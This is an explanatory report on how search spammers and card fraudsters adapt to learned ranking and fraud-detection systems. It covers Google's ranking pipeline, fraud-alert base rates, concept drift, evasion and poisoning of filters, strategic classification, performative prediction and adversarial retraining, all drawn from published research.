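# How Spammers and Fraudsters Adapt to Search Ranking and Fraud Detection, and What This Means for Robustness

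## Ranking systems, fraud detectors and the people who adapt to them

A search engine ranks web pages for a query, and a card-fraud detector separates payments that look genuine from those that look fraudulent. Both are at least partly learned systems, which engineers fit to records of past pages, clicks or payments and then apply to new ones. Someone who wants a page to rank higher than it deserves, or a stolen card to go through, can watch what the system does and adjust the page or payment accordingly. Search engines have faced this since the 1990s, and card issuers are also familiar with it, so both industries have a long record of what happens to a learned system when people try to defeat it.

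In this report, the *defender* is whoever runs the ranking system or fraud detector, and the *adversary* is whoever changes pages, transactions or accounts to get a result the defender does not want to give. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing pages or links so that they rank higher. Not everyone who does this is an adversary, and Google gives website owners advice on it. SEO becomes *search spam* when someone makes pages or links to rank higher than they deserve, against the search engine's policies. The border between acceptable SEO and search spam is disputed.

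### A page's route through a search engine

Google's guide to how its search engine works describes three stages, and a page can drop out at any of them. In the first, crawling, a program called Googlebot fetches pages, many of which it finds by following links from pages already found. It also runs each page's scripts in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites use scripts to put their content on the page. In the second stage, indexing, Google's software analyses the text, title and image descriptions, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group, and stores the results. Google does not guarantee that a page will be indexed. In the third stage, a user types a query, and the system looks up matching pages and orders them using hundreds of factors. One factor is the user's location, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and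 Hong Kong.

A *signal* is a measurable property that a system uses to rank or classify. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) groups the main search signals into relevance and importance. Relevance is how well a page's text matches the query, based for example on how often the query's words occur on the page, with extra weight for words that few other pages contain. Importance is based on incoming links and does not depend on the query. Its best-known measure is PageRank, which scores a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Google still lists PageRank among its core ranking systems, though it has changed a lot.

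The *ranking function* is the rule that turns signals into an order of results. Google keeps the details secret, but some of the outline came out in the US antitrust case over its search business. According to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a court exhibit, Google uses more than 100 raw signals. Engineers combine them into a smaller set of top-level signals, and those into a single score that sets the page's position. A top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals:

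S = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ

With a logarithm, each doubling of a raw signal adds the same amount to the score, so going from 10 to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Google also designs each signal so that increasing it either only helps or only hurts a page's ranking. Someone trying to promote a page who knows that a signal helps can keep increasing it without that signal lowering the page's score, but each equal gain in score takes a larger increase than the last.

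A second exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), explains why Google's engineers understand the ranking function better than one might expect. They shape almost every signal by hand, except for a few built on language models. They look at the data, choose a curve (often S-shaped) and set its threshold, usually with the help of a regression. Kim said they do this so that Google knows what to fix when something breaks.

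Google also removes spam, mainly with SpamBrain, a machine-learning system that checks pages, sites and links against the company's spam policies. Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain increasingly catches spam on the first visit to a page, which keeps the page out of the index. *Explaining SpamBrain* (Rijo, 2026) lists three outcomes for spam found later: the page moves down in the results, the page disappears from them, or a manipulative link stops passing value to the page it points to. Human analysts also review sites, and according to Search Engine Land's *Google webspam report*, they study how spam got past the automatic systems so that engineers can improve them. Google reported that more than 99% of search visits in 2022 were free of spam, but did not publish a method for the figure. Because the figure counts visits, it mostly reflects the pages people click on.

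### A payment's route through fraud control

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the most careful public description of how card fraud is detected. It describes a five-layer system, based on the one the researchers' industrial partner runs every day.

When a customer pays, the terminal first checks the PIN if the card has a chip, the number of attempts, whether the card is active, the balance and the spending limit. The payment then goes through blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements, for example to deny any internet payment on an unsecured website. These rules have only a few milliseconds to run and use only the details of the payment, not the customer's history, so investigators limit them to cases that are clearly fraud. A payment that passes both layers is authorised, and the shop hands over the goods.

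The system then adds context from the customer's past, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. Scoring rules, also handwritten, assign a number to suspicious combinations. In one example, a payment made less than an hour after one on a different continent gets a fraud score of 0.95. The fourth layer is a *classifier*, a model that learns to assign items to classes. Engineers train it on past payments labelled genuine or fraudulent (0 or 1 in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*), and it estimates the probability that a new payment is fraudulent. The defender picks a *threshold* and treats any payment with a probability above it as suspect.

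Payments with high scores become alerts, which go to the investigators, the fifth layer. They telephone the cardholder, record whether the payment was genuine, block the card if it was not, and look through its other recent payments. They can check only a few alerts a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore model the day's alerts as the *k* riskiest payments, where *k* is the number the staff can handle, so the effective threshold depends on staffing as well as risk. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, some newer systems ask the cardholder directly by text message, instead of by telephone, when scores are highest.

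Frauds that raise no alert are discovered only if the cardholder notices and disputes the payment, which can lead to its reversal, called a *chargeback*. If nobody complains within a set time, perhaps a month, the payment enters the training data as genuine, so most payments reach the training data late.

### What the adversaries earn and what they can see

Some search spammers earn money by showing visitors advertisements, and others, as Farooq notes, by luring them into giving away personal or financial details. Their costs can be very low. Kim recalled that "content farms", large sites that produced articles only to attract search traffic, paid students 50 cents an article for thousands of articles on each topic. Each article needed to earn only 50 cents from advertising over its whole life to cover the writer's fee.

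Card fraudsters are usually in a hurry, because the card stops working once anyone notices the fraud. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* chapter, they therefore usually make as many payments as they can. A very small decision tree trained on one week of real payments learned a rule for this pattern, which checks whether a customer made more than 13 payments in a day. A fraudster can stay under such a limit, but only by taking less from each card.

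Spammers and fraudsters see very different things. Search rankings are public, so anyone can check a page's position, change something and check again later. Google also announces many of its changes. *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (Southern, 2026) counted that update as the second of the year, and *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that another finished on 8 October after about two weeks. A spammer whose pages fell in the rankings during those two weeks could reasonably guess that the update was the cause.

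Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, told the court in an affidavit that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" and objected to giving competitors Google's internal spam scores, which might then leak. In an example quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), she said that spammers already buy or hack legitimate websites and fill them with spam, and that they could use the scores to pick the sites Google considers safest. Reid was arguing against a court order that would cost Google money, so she had reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism she describes is plausible.

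A fraudster sees less than a spammer does. The bank does not disclose its fraud scores or rules; Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had to invent example rules because the real ones are confidential. But the fraudster can see whether each payment goes through. In the five-layer design, an immediate refusal reveals something about only the terminal checks and the blocking rules, because the classifier runs after authorisation. The classifier's effect shows up later and less clearly, for example when a card that worked in the morning fails in the afternoon. Even so, a fraudster can learn from a yes or no on each attempt, and both fraudsters and spammers send test inputs to get such answers.

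### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is rare. About 0.2% of the European online payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied were fraudulent. This rarity limits how a defender can respond to anything an adversary does.

Take 100,000 payments, of which 100 are frauds. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine payments. It sounds like a good detector, and it produces these counts:

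| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The 999 are *false positives*, genuine payments that the system treats as fraud. (In search, a false positive is a genuine page that the system treats as spam.) Only 80 of the 1,079 alerts are right, about 7.4%, so an investigator makes thirteen or fourteen telephone calls for every fraud found. Statisticians call this share the *precision* of the detector and the 80% its *recall*. If π is the proportion of frauds, r the recall and f the share of genuine payments flagged, then

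precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

With π at 0.001, the second term in the denominator is more than twelve times the first. If π were the 0.2% that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found, precision would rise only to about 14%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here because, with π at 0.001, a detector that never flagged anything would get 99.9% of payments right, compared with 98.98% for this one.

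If the fraudsters then change their habits so that the detector catches 40 frauds instead of 80, the false alerts stay at 999 and precision falls to 3.8%. But total alerts drop only from 1,079 to 1,039, a change that a manager watching that total would hardly notice. Lowering the threshold might catch some of the missed frauds, but it would also flag more genuine customers, who outnumber fraudsters by nearly a thousand to one.

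The harm a mistake does depends on the system. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett (2004) observed that missing a spam email is a slight irritation, while losing a genuine one can be critical. One early filter he described labelled a message as spam only if the estimated probability exceeded 0.999. Card fraud is different because each missed fraud costs money. But investigators have limited time, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that they may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. For a website, the effects can last a long time. Google tells owners on its spam updates page that a site may improve after Google's systems have seen it comply over a period of months.

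### Drift and adaptation

A classifier trained on last year's payments will slowly become less accurate even if nobody is trying to fool it. The cause is *concept drift*, a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answers, whatever the reason for it. The standard example is the holiday season, when people buy more than usual and buy different things.

Researchers disagree about what counts as concept drift. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use the term both for changes in customers' spending and for new kinds of fraud. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, separate the two. With x as a payment's features and y as its true class, they define *covariate shift* as a change in p(x) but not p(y|x), and concept drift as a change in p(y|x). They put seasonal shopping in the first group and fraudsters who adapt in the second.

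The separation is imperfect. Suppose a card issuer sees 1,000 payments of around 400 euros at electronics shops in an ordinary week, and 10 of them are fraudulent. In a December week, the genuine payments rise from 990 to 3,990 while the frauds stay at 10. The probability that such a payment is fraudulent, p(y|x), falls from 1% to 0.25% even though the fraudsters haven't changed their behaviour. The broad definition therefore seems safer.

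*Adversarial adaptation* is a change in an adversary's behaviour made in response to a system's decisions or updates. For example, a fraud ring might use stolen cards for purchases of about 400 euros, then switch to purchases of 90 euros when the bank begins to block the larger ones. The ring would have had no reason to switch if the bank had left the 400-euro payments alone, whereas a rise in Christmas shopping would have happened whatever the bank did.

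Ordinary drift is often predictable, since events like Christmas return on known dates. In work that Lucas and Jurgovsky describe, researchers trained a classifier to guess which of two days a payment came from and used its success to measure how different the days were. The days fell into groups that matched the calendar, with working days in one, Sundays and work holidays in another, and Fridays and Saturdays in a third. A defender can prepare for changes like these, and data from last December will help next December. But data on the ring's 400-euro purchases describes something the ring has stopped doing. If the bank learns to catch the 90-euro purchases as well, the ring has a reason to change its behavior again, so each correction helps to cause the next change.

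From the data alone, it can be hard to tell whether fraudsters are adapting or payments are changing for other reasons, since both may show up only as a shift in purchase amounts. A change that begins just after a new rule, and only among the payments the rule affects, is much better evidence of adaptation than a general shift in the same month.

Fawcett made this distinction early, for email. He first documented ordinary drift by testing, week by week, whether particular words had become unusually frequent in an archive of spam from 2002. The word "christmas" surged late in the year, and words typical of a scam about Nigerian bank accounts surged in one week of spring. He then described a separate reason for drift, a perpetual "arms race" between spammers and filters. Early spam had predictable subject lines, so filters looked for them. When filters began to scan the body of the message,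 spammers broke up telltale words with stray punctuation and invisible formatting code. Some filters then stripped out this clutter and counted its presence as further evidence of spam. Spammers added ordinary English words to get past filters that weighed all the words in a message. He expected spammers to find a way around every new filter in time.

He measured the seasonal and episodic changes, but his evidence for the arms race is a history with examples. He did not test how spammers reacted to any particular filter. The paper's lasting contribution is probably its more general point that data miners were used to deploying their results in environments that do not react. He expected reactive environments to become more common and gave fraud as another example. He suggested that defenders might conceal their methods, use deception, or update faster.

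### Evasion and poisoning

The spammers in Fawcett's history changed their messages to get past an existing filter. This is *evasion*, in which the adversary alters the input and leaves the model as it is. The fraud ring that moves from 400 to 90 euros is another example. In *poisoning*, the adversary corrupts the data from which the model learns, so the model itself is wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) makes the same distinction in different terms. Its "causative" attacks influence the training data, while its "exploratory" attacks, which include evasion, do not.

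Attackers can poison training data to make a detector miss abuse or to make it flag legitimate activity. Huang and colleagues demonstrated an attack of the second kind on SpamBayes, an email filter that gives every word a spam score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in genuine mail. The attacker sends messages containing a very large vocabulary, in the extreme case a whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, ordinary words have higher spam scores, and the filter starts sending genuine mail to the spam folder. The attacker's aim is to annoy the user into turning the filter off. The attack was highly effective even when the attacker's messages made up a small percentage of the training set.

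In another of their experiments, the attacker instead taught a detector to miss attacks. The detector looked for abnormal traffic on a computer network and was retrained every week. The attacker added a little more traffic each week, so the detector came to accept large volumes as normal. Increases of 5% or 15% a week made it miss attacks within a few weeks. An increase of 1% a week took many weeks but was harder to notice.

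These were researchers' experiments, whereas the attacks that Huang and colleagues knew spammers to use against working filters were mostly evasion. One would expect this, because evasion succeeds as soon as one message gets through, while poisoning has no effect until the model is retrained. Fraud detectors can still be poisoned, because undisputed payments enter the training data as genuine. If a cardholder overlooks a fraudulent payment, the classifier is therefore trained to accept similar ones. This is only a labelling error when it happens by accident, but it becomes poisoning if a fraudster deliberately causes it by keeping payments small enough to escape notice.

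Search engines are similarly vulnerable to false clicks. Google uses records of what users click on both as a signal and as data for fitting other signals, so false clicks could in principle distort the click signal itself and the signals fitted to it. Nayak said that Google avoids simply training its systems to predict clicks, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate.

An attempt to evade a filter can also poison its training data. A spammer who pads a message with everyday words only wants it delivered. But if the recipient marks it as spam and the filter retrains on it, the filter will treat those words as slightly more suspicious and be a little more likely to misclassify the next genuine email that contains them.

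## Gaming, improvement and the cost of manipulation

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models one round of the arms race between spammers and filters as a game and calculates the best move for each side. The defender gains from correct decisions, loses from mistakes, and may also have to pay to measure a feature. Measuring costs almost nothing for email, but a counter-terrorism check can need staff and expensive equipment. The adversary gains when a malicious item passes as innocent, but loses something for each feature it changes to achieve this. Genuine senders are not players in the game, since they write the same emails whatever the filter does.

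The filter in the study uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the evidence up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(genuine)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | genuine)]

Words more common in genuine mail have negative terms, so they lower the score. The filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the simplest version, he can only add words, each word costs 1, and a delivered message earns him 20. He starts with the words that lower the score most, and gives up on any message that would need more than about 20 added words.

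A defender who knows all this can work backwards from each incoming message. The adversary-aware filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. A message with just enough innocent words to get under the threshold then looks suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They counted blocking a genuine message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any tampering and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. When the spammer added words, the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

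The recovery in the first test is almost complete because the filter is built with exact knowledge of what the spammer will do. It also blocked no genuine messages, whereas the ordinary filter blocked two. Its design assumes that a spammer will disguise a message whenever he can do so at an acceptable cost, so it treats an undisguised message as genuine. A lazy spammer who sent the original text would therefore get through. The test also assumes that the spammer knows the filter's word probabilities and both sides' costs, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

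Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, with each side learning from the latest one. In the version with added words, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The innocent words the spammer used most appeared in so much spam that the next filter no longer classed them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam again, and the following filter classed them as innocent once more.

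### What it costs to move a score

Only spammers adapt in that game, but in many other settings honest people also adjust to the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this with two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can change his features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), which he does if the gain from acceptance exceeds the cost. Jury wants the classifications made after these changes to be correct for people's original features. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well and starts to use the number of books in admissions, so parents can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

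Suppose, for example, that every agent has an honest score between 0 and 1, that the defender wants to accept those at 0.5 or above, and that acceptance is worth 1. Raising a score by a full unit costs 5, so agents will raise their scores by at most 0.2, assuming they still move when they would exactly break even. With the threshold at 0.5, everyone from 0.3 upward passes. The defender can restore the intended cut by raising the threshold to 0.7, since only agents who start at 0.5 or above will then find it worthwhile to reach it. But an honest agent at 0.55, who used to pass at no cost, now has to raise their score by 0.15, which costs 0.75.

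If the cost of a unit then falls to 2, agents can climb by up to 0.5, and everyone from 0.2 upward passes again. The defender would have to raise the threshold to 1.0.

| Threshold | Cost per unit | Lowest honest score that passes | Paid by the agent at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

In general, if acceptance is worth v and raising a score by one unit costs k, the threshold has to rise by v/k. An agent who starts a distance d above the intended cut then incurs a cost of v − kd, if that is positive. As k falls, correcting for manipulation therefore imposes a higher cost on honest agents near the cut. If k fell below 2, the threshold would have to be above 1, the highest possible score, so no threshold would restore the intended cut.

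At the corrected threshold, agents below 0.5 don't bother to move, because they can't profit from it. The only people who still inflate their scores are the ones who deserved to pass anyway. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave this cost a name and a definition. The *social burden* of a classifier is the average of the lowest cost at which each deserving person can get accepted:

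B = E[ min c(x, x′) over all accepted x′ | y = 1 ]

where y = 1 marks the deserving. If honest scores in the example are spread evenly and everyone at 0.5 or above is deserving, the burden is 0 at the original threshold, 0.2 when the threshold is 0.7 and a unit costs 5, and 0.5 when the threshold is 1.0 and a unit costs 2.

Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever a better score takes more work to reach. Any threshold that is more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also puts a greater burden on deserving people. They recommend a threshold between that one and the most accurate one, depending on how much each kind of harm matters. They also showed that the burden can fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold would require more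 of them to raise their scores, and by a larger amount. The score and repayment data are real, but the researchers assumed how much work it takes to raise a score, so the sizes of the gaps they calculated are only illustrative.

In search, the honest agent at 0.55 might be a small shop with a useful website that has to hire an SEO consultant because its competitors have. Card payments are closer to the game Dalvi and colleagues described, since an honest cardholder doesn't change how she shops to look genuine. When a bank becomes stricter, she has to deal with refused payments and calls from investigators.

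Real systems use many signals, and some cost more to manipulate than others. In the model of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), a classifier adds up weighted features, and each agent changes whichever feature raises the total most per unit of cost. The best linear classifier keeps the old weights and raises the threshold by the most that an agent can profitably add to its score. One easily manipulated signal with a large weight therefore makes the whole score easy to manipulate. A defender can also reduce that signal's weight, but then loses whatever honest information it carried. Milli and colleagues give the example of likes on a social network, which may predict a page's quality but are easy to fake.

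How hard it is to find a good classifier depends on the form of the costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for what they call separable costs, c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}, such as the price of the extra books in the books example. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP.

They also tested the method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set the cost of each change according to what a spammer would lose by making it. Removing a link or a telephone number had a high cost, because the spam would no longer do its job, while adding words had a low cost. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when it was trained on costs that were deliberately somewhat wrong and the spammers did only a little gaming. This is encouraging,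 since no defender knows the costs exactly, but the spammers' reactions were simulated.

### Telling gaming from improvement

The example assumes that raising a score changes nothing else about the agent, which is odd for some of the things people do to rank higher. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) separates *gaming*, which is effort that only raises the measured features, from *improvement*, which is effort that raises the quality behind them. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) draws the same distinction in causal terms. An agent improves by changing a feature that causes the outcome the defender cares about, and games by changing one that doesn't.

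Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If both count equally, an hour of studying is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying is worth 3. To match an hour of studying on both the test and the homework, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all.

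In general, some sensible grading scheme can make the student study if and only if earning the same points as an hour of studying would take at least an hour of cheating and copying. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, matching an hour of studying would take 2/5 + 2/5 of an hour, or 48 minutes, so the teacher would have to make cheating harder before changing the grading could help.

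Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any scheme in which higher marks never hurt can encourage real effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Google's use of a weighted sum of signals is therefore not an obstacle in itself. Whether people game it depends on how much easier it is to fake the signals than to earn them. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could rank restaurants by both ratings and visits. A restaurant can pay for false reviews or false visits, but better food improves both its ratings and its visits.

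Some SEO is easy to classify as gaming or improvement, and the rest is hard. Rewriting a page to make it clearer is improvement, because readers benefit even if its ranking doesn't change. It would be gaming if the page's owner broke up good sentences only because he believed that the search engine ranks pages with short sentences higher.

Buying a link is gaming because it doesn't improve the page, yet PageRank counts the link as another site's recommendation. The link may bring in some readers, as an advertisement would, but that doesn't make it evidence of the page's quality.

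A harder case is a software company that publishes a list of the ten best accounting programs and puts its own first. The list may contain accurate prices and useful comparisons that help readers, but the company would probably have ranked itself first however good the other programs were. A search engine or language model benefits from using the list for price information, but is misled if it counts the list as a vote for the company's product. The same page can therefore be an improvement with respect to one signal and gaming with respect to another.

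In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator decides which kinds of effort are desirable. This may partly explain why the border between acceptable SEO and search spam is so disputed, since the search engine draws it and website owners have different interests. Card fraud has no such grey area, because a fraudster never has the right to use a stolen card, so every change he makes to get a payment through is gaming.

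### When retraining settles down

The models of Hardt and of Kleinberg end after one move by each side. But when a bank retrains its classifier every month, fraudsters respond to each new model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this process settles. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

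Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how bad its errors are. In each round, the defender finds the model that would have been best on the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *stable* if this retraining step returns the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower loss on the resulting data. Retraining searches only for a stable model, which may not be optimal.

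Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the theorem. The symbols mean the following:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The movement of the data is an "earth mover's distance", the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth.
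- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on how sharply it curves upward around its minimum. When γ is large, the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes when the data or the parameters change. When β is large, a small change in the data can pull the best model a long way.

One round of retraining shows why the condition works. Two models that differ by a distance d produce data that differ by at most εd. Retraining on those data gives two new models that differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is below 1, the difference shrinks every round and the models converge.

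An example adapted from a proof in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated retraining can converge or diverge. The model is a single number θ that predicts another number z, which depends on θ through z = 1 + εθ. With γ = β = 1, retraining sets the new θ to the latest z. Suppose θ starts at 0. If ε is 0.5, θ goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching a stable point at 2. If ε is 1.5, θ goes to 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and keeps growing. If ε is 1, there is no stable point.

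For fraud detection, this means that retraining settles if fraudsters react mildly to each change in the model, but may never settle if they react strongly. A bank would struggle to tell which case applies, because to measure ε, the strength of the reaction, it would have to deploy different models and watch how the fraud changed. Strong reactions seem quite possible. If a slightly stricter limit makes one kind of purchase unprofitable, a fraud ring may abandon it completely, so a small change in the model produces a large change in the data.

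Retraining can also settle on a model that performs badly. Perdomo and colleagues showed that under additional conditions the stable and optimal models are close together, but how close depends on the constants. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the stable model has the highest loss of any model whenever ε is more than half of γ/β. Retraining in that example still converges when ε is below γ/β, so between those two values it converges to the worst model available. A bank's fraud losses may therefore stop changing at a level that is very favorable to fraudsters.

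*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that shift partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons. If at least a share α of the shift always comes from outside, the condition loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). With α at 0.4, the data can be about 1.7 times as sensitive as before. But the outside changes also move the stable point itself. When a bank retrains its model through December, for example, Christmas shopping keeps moving the point that retraining is meant to reach.

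### Who moves faster

Whether the defender or the adversary adapts faster also matters. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses a spam filter to explain why. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write emails that beat that filter. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours while spammers rewrite their emails once a week, an email that beats the current filter is of little use because the filter will soon change. Spammers then do better to write emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted to them.

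The slower side therefore becomes the leader, meaning that it commits to a choice and the other side then makes its best reply. When the adversary is faster, the defender leads. A new model's accuracy on last month's data is then a poor predictor of its performance, because the adversary will have adapted to the model for most of its time in use. In the threshold example, a slow defender should immediately choose 0.7, even though 0.5 would have been right for the old data.

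Zrnic and colleagues studied a standard case in which the defender uses logistic regression (a common method for estimating probabilities) and agents change their features but not their true class. They proved that both sides do better if the agents lead, meaning that the agents adapt more slowly than the defender. A fast defender can get this result just by retraining often. But agents can also exploit a defender that reacts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then log back on.

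They assume the defender can choose its speed, which they think is realistic for large online platforms. A search engine probably can, at least for its automatic systems. A card issuer has less choice, because it has to wait for cardholders to report fraud, while a fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment went through. The issuer will therefore often have to be the leader.

### Practising on simulated evasion

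A slow defender can try to work out the adversary's next moves in advance. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call ordinary relearning a weak solution, because adversaries usually evade a new classifier quickly and people have to label many new examples before each update. Their method, RAD, first trains a classifier in the usual way. A program then searches for the best way to change each malicious training example so that it gets past the classifier, taking the cost of the changes into account. RAD adds the altered examples that get past the classifier to the training data, still labelled malicious, and trains again. It repeats this until the program finds no new ones, usually after 5 to 20 rounds.

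If the process stops, the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest loss that any classifier of the same kind could achieve against the simulated adversary on the training data. This is because, when no new disguises appear, the training data already contain the adversary's best reply to the final classifier, along with the originals and all the earlier disguises. The training loss includes all of these, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best replies alone. The bound is no longer guaranteed if the defender removes some of the added examples to restore the original balance between malicious and genuine ones.

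The oscillation that Dalvi and colleagues saw suggests why keeping old disguises helps. Their filter learned only from the latest round, so it retained nothing about the innocent words the spammer had used two rounds before. RAD keeps every disguise it has found, so it should block a spammer who goes back to an old one.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, tested three types of classifier on emails from the energy company Enron, using the frequencies of 2,000 words, and on images of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifiers did badly when the attacker's cost function put only a small penalty on changes. The retrained ones stayed accurate at almost any penalty, and were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones when there was no attacker. They also stayed accurate when the defender had assumed the wrong cost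 function. An exact method for the same problem did about as well but could handle only a few dozen features.

Li and colleagues then used data from an earlier experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The participants were much less successful than the simulated attacks, and the researchers conclude that such simulations probably overstate the danger in many settings. This may be true of the average spammer, but professionals have a business to protect, and they have more time and more reason to keep trying than the participants did.

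The larger limitation is that RAD prepares only for attacks its simulated adversary can carry out. The bound no longer applies if real attackers find better disguises than the program does. A program that changes words can't simulate a spammer who puts the text in an image, and a fraud simulation that changes amounts and times can't produce a new way to steal cards.

### Where the assumptions fail

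In most of these models, agents know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points to evidence that people sometimes put effort into changing their features in the wrong direction, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) models people whose biases lead them to misjudge the classifier. Such mistakes can hurt honest people. If the defender in the example raises the threshold to 0.7 and nobody realises that they need to move, everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 is rejected, though all of them deserved to pass.

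Knowledge of how to game a system also spreads over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that a defender raise the threshold gradually, as people learn how the system works. Secrecy may slow this learning, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider it a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

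The cost of manipulation also changes over time. Content farms once paid students 50 cents for an article, and software that writes one for less has the same effect as the fall in cost from 5 to 2 in the example. A threshold or signal weight that was right for the old cost is then wrong, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

A similar problem affects the theory of performative prediction, in which D(θ) never changes. If a bank goes back to a model it used two years ago, the theory predicts it will see the same fraud as it did then. But real fraudsters have learned in the meantime and may already know how to beat the old model, in which case the bank would face the fraud it saw just before retiring that model, or something new.

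Finally, most of these models rely on the fact that a classifier can accept everyone who reaches the threshold. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that an agent facing a classifier needs only enough effort to be reasonably sure of passing, while one facing a score always has a reason to do more. Search creates even more pressure, because only one page can be first. If the owners of every page on a topic buy the same number of links, they have all paid, but the order may be the same as before. Any owner who then buys one more link gains an advantage, and the others have to respond.

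## How a ranking signal loses its value once it is targeted

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law comes from economics but fits search well. A search engine can't directly measure whether a page will help the person who searched, so it relies on signals that tend to accompany helpful pages. Once a signal affects rankings, website owners have a reason to produce it whether or not their pages are helpful.

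*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure M as the sum of the true goal G and a random discrepancy ξ. The risk of maximising M depends on how often large discrepancies occur. If discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if huge discrepancies are more common than equally huge values of G, a higher M is associated with a lower G among the top scorers, and maximising M does harm.

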